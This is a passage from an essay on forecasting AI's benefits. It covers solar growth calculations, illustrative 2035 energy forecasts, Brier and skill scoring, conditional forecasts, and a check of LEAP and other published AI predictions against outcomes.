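That leaves out the factories. An aluminium smelter, for instance, takes energy to build, and about 16 days pass before the energy used in its production equals the energy that went into building it. In a stable economy this hardly matters, because the smelter runs for decades. In an economy growing at a rate *r* per day, the average machine is only 1/*r* days old, so each factory's cost has to be spread over much less output. Binder multiplies each process's share of the 10.4 days by the break-even time of its factory, and the products add up to 154. The payback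 time becomes 10.4 + 154*r*, and the growth rate has to satisfy

*r* × (10.4 + 154*r*) = 1

The solution is *r* ≈ 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in making materials and building factories raise the doubling time to 16 days.

| Version of the calculation | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Binder's design, with factories that cost no energy | 7 days |
| Counting the factories | 13 days |
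| Counting the factories and delays | 16 days |
| Binder's design, with factories like today's and no delays | 32 days |
| Today's solar farms, in an economy where robots do the work | 13 months |

All five rows assume free robot labour, but the next most important assumption is that the equipment is extremely light and has to last only one year. Using today's factories makes growth about two and a half times slower, while using today's solar farms makes it about 25 times slower than the 16-day version. Ordinary panels weigh over 10 kg per square metre because their owners want them to survive 25 years of weather, but lasting that long adds little to a system that doubles every few weeks.

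Even with lives this short, replacing all the film every year would take only about 3% of the system's output (10.4/365) if the system stopped growing, not counting the factories. But supplying the 18 terawatts the world uses now would take about 680,000 square kilometres of film, nearly the area of Texas. The film contains lead, and someone would have to collect and replace all of it every year.

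Some of the parts don't work well enough yet. The light-absorbing materials, called perovskites, have to survive a year outdoors, and researchers have tested the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours. The design also needs caesium, and known reserves would run out at around 100 terawatts, though Binder thinks other designs could avoid it. Binder used Anthropic's Claude to help design the system and estimate the size of the factories, so other engineers would need to check those estimates.

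### How much would fast solar speed up everything else?

The design with batteries and a 1,000 km power line has a shortest doubling time of sixteen days. Without the long power line it would be about ten days, but other industries may be slower than either. Using figures for American industry in 2017, Binder calculates that an economy run by robots could grow at a rate of at most 1.15 a year, doubling every seven months. If energy were free, the doubling time would fall only to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would limit growth instead. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he uses a more cautious figure of roughly one doubling a year for a fully automated economy without further breakthroughs. According to the summary of his interview in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, that result holds even with heavy regulation.

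Binder thinks robots and computer chips are more likely than energy to be obstacles, but harder to analyse because their supply chains are so long. A commenter on his *AI industrial takeoff part 1* had also expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, and thought doubling their production every year with current technology could be tricky.

Robots are far from replacing whole construction crews. In March 2026, Energy Central's *This friendly robot just installed 100 MW of solar power* described machines at a Californian solar farm that helped crews install up to 24 panels per worker per hour, nearly twice the usual rate. The machines sped up one task, but people still worked alongside them, and others made the panels and connected the farm to the grid.

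Vasco Grilo, who reposted the podcast in which Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder, thinks these analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. The same limit applied to Tsiolkovsky. Binder's calculation is good evidence against the claim that rapid growth in clean energy is physically impossible, but much weaker evidence about 2035, when landowners, planning authorities and voters will still influence what gets built.

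### A best-case forecast for energy in 2035

The following forecast is illustrative, and its condition is far more modest than Binder's.

> Suppose that by 31 December 2030, at least three companies sell robots that build solar farms with a tenth of the labour per megawatt that crews needed in 2025. Suppose also that the United States, the European Union, China and India decide within 12 months on nine in ten applications to connect a power plant to the grid. Three grid engineers, named in advance, will judge whether both conditions hold. If both hold, each outcome below has the stated probability.

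| Measure | Starting value | Threshold for 2035 | Comparison forecast | Source | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US household electricity price per kilowatt-hour, in 2024 dollars | 16.5 cents (2024) | At most 13 cents | 16.5 cents | US Energy Information Administration | 15% |
| Low-carbon share of the world's electricity | 41% (2024) | At least 70% | 57% | Ember, annual review | 15% |
| Median time from connection request to operation, new US power plants | About 5 years (2023) | At most 2.5 years | 5 years | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, annual survey | 30% |
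| World CO2 emissions from burning fuel | 35 billion tonnes (2024) | At most 30 billion tonnes | 35 billion tonnes | IEA | 10% |

The first figures that each source publishes for 2035 settle the forecast.

**Price.** The comparison forecast assumes that prices rise only with inflation. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* explains that the crisis in the Middle East has temporarily raised the cost of generating electricity. The forecast therefore starts from 2024, because a forecaster who started from a crisis year could take credit for the recovery. Very cheap solar panels would lower only part of the bill, since roughly 40% of what American households pay for electricity goes to power lines and other delivery costs. If those costs stay the same, generation has to become about a third cheaper for the price to fall 21%, from 16.5 to 13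 cents. The IEA thinks data centres can raise prices where supply is tight and lower them where power plants have spare capacity.

The comparison forecast of 57% clean electricity in 2035 assumes that the share rises by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The IEA expects electricity demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. At 3.5% a year, the world would generate about 45,000 TWh in 2035, up from 31,000 TWh in 2024. Reaching 70% would then require about 19,000 TWh more clean electricity than in 2024, compared with 13,000 TWh on the existing trend.

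Binder's system could supply the difference of 6,000 TWh a year if it started from one gigawatt and kept doubling for about five months. The probability is still only 15% because the condition includes robots that install panels, but not robots that also build the factories, the power lines and more robots.

**Connection times** have the highest probability because there is a precedent. American power plants that opened in 2008 had typically waited less than two years. The condition makes the outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because projects still need transformers and cables after a quick decision, and the IEA found that waiting times for both had doubled in three years. New lines take four to eight years to build in rich countries. AI could help by getting more out of existing lines. The IEA estimates that remote sensors and AI-based management could free up to 175 gigawatts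 of transmission capacity worldwide, more than the growth in data-centre load it expects by 2030.

This measure can also get worse when grid operators make progress. If they connect projects that have been waiting since 2028, the median wait for plants opening in 2035 will go up. The forecaster should therefore also predict the median for projects that applied after 2030.

**Emissions.** If the additional 6,000 TWh of clean electricity replaced a mixture of coal and gas, it would avoid about 4.2 billion tonnes of CO2. Adding all of the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes of savings from wider use of AI gives 5.6 billion, just enough to bring emissions below 30 billion. This outcome has the lowest probability because both reductions would have to happen almost in full, and cheap electricity would have to replace fossil fuels instead of adding to the energy people use. Savings from meat substitutes wouldn't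 count, because most of a cow's emissions don't come from burning fuel. The forecast includes AI's own electricity use by counting emissions from the power plants that supply data centres.

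## How to score best-case forecasts over the years

The illustrative forecasts for work, health and energy give probabilities for 13 outcomes in 2035. The Brier score combines such results into a single number.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a regulator will approve a drug designed by generative AI, a 30% chance that clinical trials will get a year shorter, and a 10% chance that cancer deaths will fall by a third. Only the approval happens. Counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, we square each gap and take the average:

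((0.80 − 1)² + (0.30 − 0)² + (0.10 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.047

Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the gaps makes honesty the best strategy. If you believe something has a 70% chance, you can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and a worse 0.30 by saying 100%. With plain gaps, you could expect 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve your score. Statisticians call a score "proper" if nobody can expect to improve it by misreporting what they believe. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the plain gap as an example of an improper score. It also subtracts the Brier score from 1, so that higher is better, which makes it useful to check which version a source uses.

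### Beating the trend

A score of 0.25 is easy to beat, since many hopeful events are unlikely and anyone can say so. A better opponent is someone who only extends existing trends. Suppose that person gave the same three events 60%, 20% and 10%, which scores 0.07. Then

skill = 1 − (score / comparison score) = 1 − 0.047 / 0.07 ≈ 0.33

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the trend, and a negative number is worse than the trend. The same forecaster would have a much higher skill, 0.81, against someone who always says 50%, but that comparison is much less informative.

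The comparison forecast has to be a probability too. In the health forecast, the threshold is 100 cancer deaths per 100,000 people and the trend is 120. If the errors in past extrapolations over the same number of years had a standard deviation of, say, 8, then 100 is 2.5 standard deviations below the trend, and the chance of reaching it on trend alone is about 0.6%.

Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes many outcomes. Suppose that each of a set of events has a 70% chance of happening. Someone who says 70% beats someone who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per event, while luck typically moves the difference by about 0.09. The better forecaster's lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent events. Thirteen outcomes in 2035 are far too few, so we need forecasts from many people on many questions, including some that will be resolved soon.

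### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts on this scale through a panel called LEAP, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes. The panel began in June 2025 and has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Each monthly wave has five or six questions, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations.

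People who agree to spend 40 minutes a month on AI forecasts may not be typical experts. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of top AI companies made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results hardly changed.

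The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, was about benefits. These are the median expert forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*:

| Measure | Recent value | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
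| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| World life satisfaction (0–10), 2040 | 5.44 | 5.5–5.6 | 5.5–5.6 |

If AI progresses rapidly, experts expect growth in rich economies to reach 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2%. They expect a smaller increase in developing economies, from 4.4% in 2025 to close to 6%, far below Amodei's dream scenario of 20%. Some forecasters argued that robots and AI could bring manufacturing back to rich countries at the expense of poorer ones.

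Most of these forecasts can't be checked for decades. An exception is how much American chatbot users would want to be paid to give up AI for a month. Experts put it at about $450 in 2026 and, if progress is rapid, $1,500 in 2030.

### When the condition never comes true

The forecasts for rapid progress count only if progress is rapid by 2030. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave that a 14% chance, which implies an 86% chance that nobody will ever score those forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains that prediction markets refund everyone's money when a forecast's condition isn't met. If progress isn't rapid, someone who forecast a life expectancy of 95 would therefore have the same record as someone who forecast 950.

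Better mathematics can't make a forecast testable if its condition never occurs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that a proper score stays proper if judges apply it only to the condition that occurred. But the forecaster can then say anything about the other conditions without affecting the score. Someone who makes ten best-case forecasts, each with its own independent 14% condition, has a 22% chance of never being scored. If all ten share one condition, the chance is 86%.

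The simplest remedy is to have forecasters also give a probability for the condition. An optimist who gives rapid progress a 60% chance scores 0.36 if it doesn't happen, while an economist who says 14% scores 0.02. The optimist then gets a worse score for relying on an unlikely condition, even though the promised benefits remain untested.

Forecasters can also say what they expect if the condition fails. Someone might give cancer deaths a 10% chance of falling to the threshold if the condition holds and a 1% chance if it doesn't, and judges can always score one of the two. If both numbers are the same, the forecaster doesn't think the condition matters. LEAP's slow and rapid forecasts don't cover every case, because its scenarios also include moderate progress. In the first wave, the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves about half for moderate.

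Short-term indicators help most if forecasters say in advance how much each one would change their minds. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar in a small pilot. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how AI progress and society would change if AI systems achieved certain test results.

Take someone who gives a best case for health a 10% chance. They think AI-discovered drugs would succeed in 60% of Phase 2 trials by 2029 in half of the futures where the best case comes true, but in only a tenth of the others. If that happens, their probability should rise to

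(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 0.05 / 0.14 ≈ 36%

If it doesn't happen, the probability should fall to about 6%. A forecaster who still says 10% in 2030 has to explain what was wrong with the earlier numbers.

### Did AI cause the improvement?

Even if the condition holds and the benefit arrives, AI may not have caused it. In Alexander's example, a bad economy helps the Democrats win an election and then stays bad. A forecast that the economy will do badly if they win can then be right even though voting for them did no harm. Similarly, an investment boom could pay for both rapid AI progress and a lot of other growth. So the 1.1 million fewer deaths a year in LEAP's rapid scenario are not an estimate of how many lives AI would save.

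Writing down the expected trend in advance stops people from choosing a convenient one later. The choice can matter a lot. Economists expect labor force participation in 2050 to be 4.2 percentage points lower with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, but 7.2 points lower than the Congressional Budget Office's projection of 62.2%, which Karger and colleagues also cite. Even a trend recorded in advance can't allow for a pandemic or a new weight-loss drug, and the final figures won't separate their effects from AI's.

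Comparing early and late adopters removes some of those other causes. Imagine that 100 hospitals start using AI to read scans in 2027 and another 100 wait until 2031. By 2030, the share of cancers that doctors find late has fallen from 20% to 15% in the first group and from 22% to 20% in the second. The estimated effect of AI is

(15 − 20) − (20 − 22) = −3 percentage points

The comparison cancels out anything that helped both groups equally, such as a national screening campaign. But hospitals that adopt early often have more money and better managers, so they might have improved faster anyway. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel before 2027, though that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to do so. Using a lottery to decide which hospitals go first would be better.

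This method also needs a comparison group that doesn't have the technology. It works for scans and tutors, but a new drug may reach every hospital at once, leaving no such group. There is also no otherwise identical United States that adopts AI ten years later, so we may have to accept a wide range of estimates for AI's effect on GDP.

Alexander thinks AI forecasters could eventually help, because they can work through over a thousand combinations of ten possible causes, which would be unreasonable to ask of a person. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing how well they do this with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a real economy.

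### LEAP's record by late 2026

Results are already in, or nearly in, for several of LEAP's questions:

| Question | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Longest coding task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
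| Best score on FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% chance | Apparently yes, in September 2026, but not yet formally validated |

The outcomes for work hours and mathematics come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd is on the panel and also grades his own forecasts. FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student several days, and the Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical questions.

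The experts' forecast for the share of work hours assisted by AI looks too low, even though they overestimated how much the share would grow. LEAP settles the question with a study from the St. Louis Fed or a similar one that a panel chooses, according to Mantic's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*. When the experts answered, LEAP told them that the share in late 2024 was 2%. Murphy and colleagues later replaced this with 4.1%, the midpoint of a revised estimate. The experts had therefore expected the share to double, but it rose by about 40%.

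LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the 33% result, and a reader there points out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. Todd gives 53%, which would be eight. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low either way, but with so few problems, a 7-point miss is a difference of only one problem.

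The task-length forecast was almost out of date before the survey ended. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the starting figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and that METR published the 3.1-hour result on 8 May.

Formal validation of the Millennium Prize solution could take several years, according to Todd. If the solution holds up, the median expert's 60% forecast will have a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but forecasts with nearer deadlines will score far worse. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which would score 0.86. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance for that year, which would score 0.90.

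Forecasters made the same mistake in an earlier tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the results AI achieved on three tests. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, those probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.50 for experts and 0.77 for superforecasters, so both groups would have done better by saying 50% every time.

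Forecasters can underestimate AI's test scores without underestimating its benefits. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters underestimated test scores but, if anything, slightly overestimated economic indicators. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Someone's record on AI test scores may therefore be a poor guide to how well they can forecast deaths from malaria.

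### One public list, checked

In December 2025, Richard Ren and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety published *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, a list of 34 dated predictions with a probability for each. They wrote it because they found "AI is going to change everything" too vague to be useful. Their probabilities range from 40% to 90% and average 72%, so if they are well calibrated, about 24 of the 34 predictions should come true.

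One forecast gave an 85% chance that an AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. The forecast's scoring rule doesn't specify whose test run counts. That choice could change the result considerably, since an 85% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.02 if the answer is yes and 0.72 if it is no.

They also gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026, AI would "meaningfully outperform" most trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. "Meaningfully" needed a definition before that deadline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. A year earlier they had won by 20. Only four of the ten professionals beat every AI system.

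An AI team that ties with professionals is probably better than most trained people, so it seems fairer to judge the forecast as a yes, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. A judge who required a clear win over the professionals would say no, and the score would be 0.36.

A third prediction came true early and scores 0.01. They gave a 90% chance that by March 2027, AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more at least half the time. In May 2026, AI could already complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, and on METR's tests the task length for 50% success has usually been several times the length for 80% success.

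The hopeful predictions come later, and some are conditional on humanity's survival. For example, Ren and Khoja give a 75% chance that a therapy will substantially slow or reverse ageing before 2040, *if humanity still exists*. If it doesn't, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Ren and Khoja take that condition seriously, since they also give an 80% chance that historians in 2060 will agree that humanity faced more than a one-in-three risk of catastrophe. If the chance of surviving until 2040 were 85%, the overall chance of the therapy would be 0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 64%.

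They also acknowledge that their predictions are correlated. A long slowdown in AI would make many of the predictions fail together, so the list provides much less evidence about the forecasters' judgement than 34 independent predictions would.

### Targets, and forecasts that change the outcome

The length of clinical trials, like a PISA score, can become a target. A regulator who wanted to cut it from 8.3 years to 6.5 could accept weaker evidence, so reviewers should also track the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons within five years. Judges could also keep a few measures secret until the final review. LEAP similarly keeps the criteria for its best-explanation prizes private so that participants can't tailor their explanations to them.

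Forecasts can also change what happens by changing what people do. Suppose there is a 60% chance of mass unemployment if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts, and that the government is as likely to act as the published forecast is high. If a forecaster announces a probability *q*, the true chance becomes

0.6 × (1 − *q*) + 0.1 × *q* = 0.6 − 0.5*q*

If a forecaster announces 60%, people believe it and the true chance falls to 30%, which makes the forecast wrong. Only an announcement of 40% matches the chance it produces. The Brier score still slightly favours announcing 42.5%, because this moves the true chance further from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict. A score that normally rewards honest forecasts can stop doing so when the forecast affects the outcome.

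The forecaster can avoid this by publishing two conditional probabilities, 60% if the government doesn't act and 10% if it does. Both stay correct whatever the government decides, as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through that decision. But some forecasters can affect the outcome directly, as when the head of an AI company predicts a delay and then causes it, so reviewers should score their forecasts separately.

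### A yearly review

A review every October would suit the American income figures, which usually come out in September. For the three illustrative forecasts, the schedule could look like this:

| When | What the reviewers do |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Publish the wording, the trends, and every probability, including those for the conditions and for what happens if they fail |
| Every October | Settle what has come due, collect new probabilities, and publish scores and skill |
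| October 2030 | Decide whether the condition for health was met by the end of 2029 |
| October 2031 | Decide whether the conditions for work and energy were met by the end of 2030 |
| October 2036 and 2037 | Settle the outcomes for 2035 as the figures appear |

Forecasters should update their probabilities each year, but their score should still include the earlier ones. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance one year, 40% the next, and 90% the year after, just before it happens. The last forecast alone scores 0.01, while the average over the three years is 0.34. The average is fairer to someone who said 70% from the beginning.

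The judges should be people who don't gain from the answer. Kurzweil graded himself generously, and a dispute over AI forecasters gives another reason to use outsiders. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the test sorts its questions badly. For example, the test treats whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record as a question about events instead of data. The objection may be right, but neither organisation would be a good judge of it. Two outsiders could settle each forecast separately, without knowing who made it, and a third could decide when they disagree.

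Judges also have to apply the rule as written, even when the result feels wrong. LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension didn't count because the models had already been released. A forecaster who had read the rule carefully deserves the credit, even though many people would call the suspension a restriction.

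Finally, reviewers should publicly log every change. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a good example. It dates each set of forecasts and marks which questions later changed or became void. Dates matter because someone forecasting in late July knows things that someone forecasting in mid-June did not.

LEAP needed this kind of correction. It had asked what share of its panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but at first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. The two can differ. If rapid progress has a 20% chance, and 80% of panellists would choose it if it happened while 10% would choose it by mistake if it didn't, the expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem. A log entry for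 such a change should give the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason. If the change affects what a forecaster was answering, the old forecast should keep its wording and score, and the new wording should start a new forecast.
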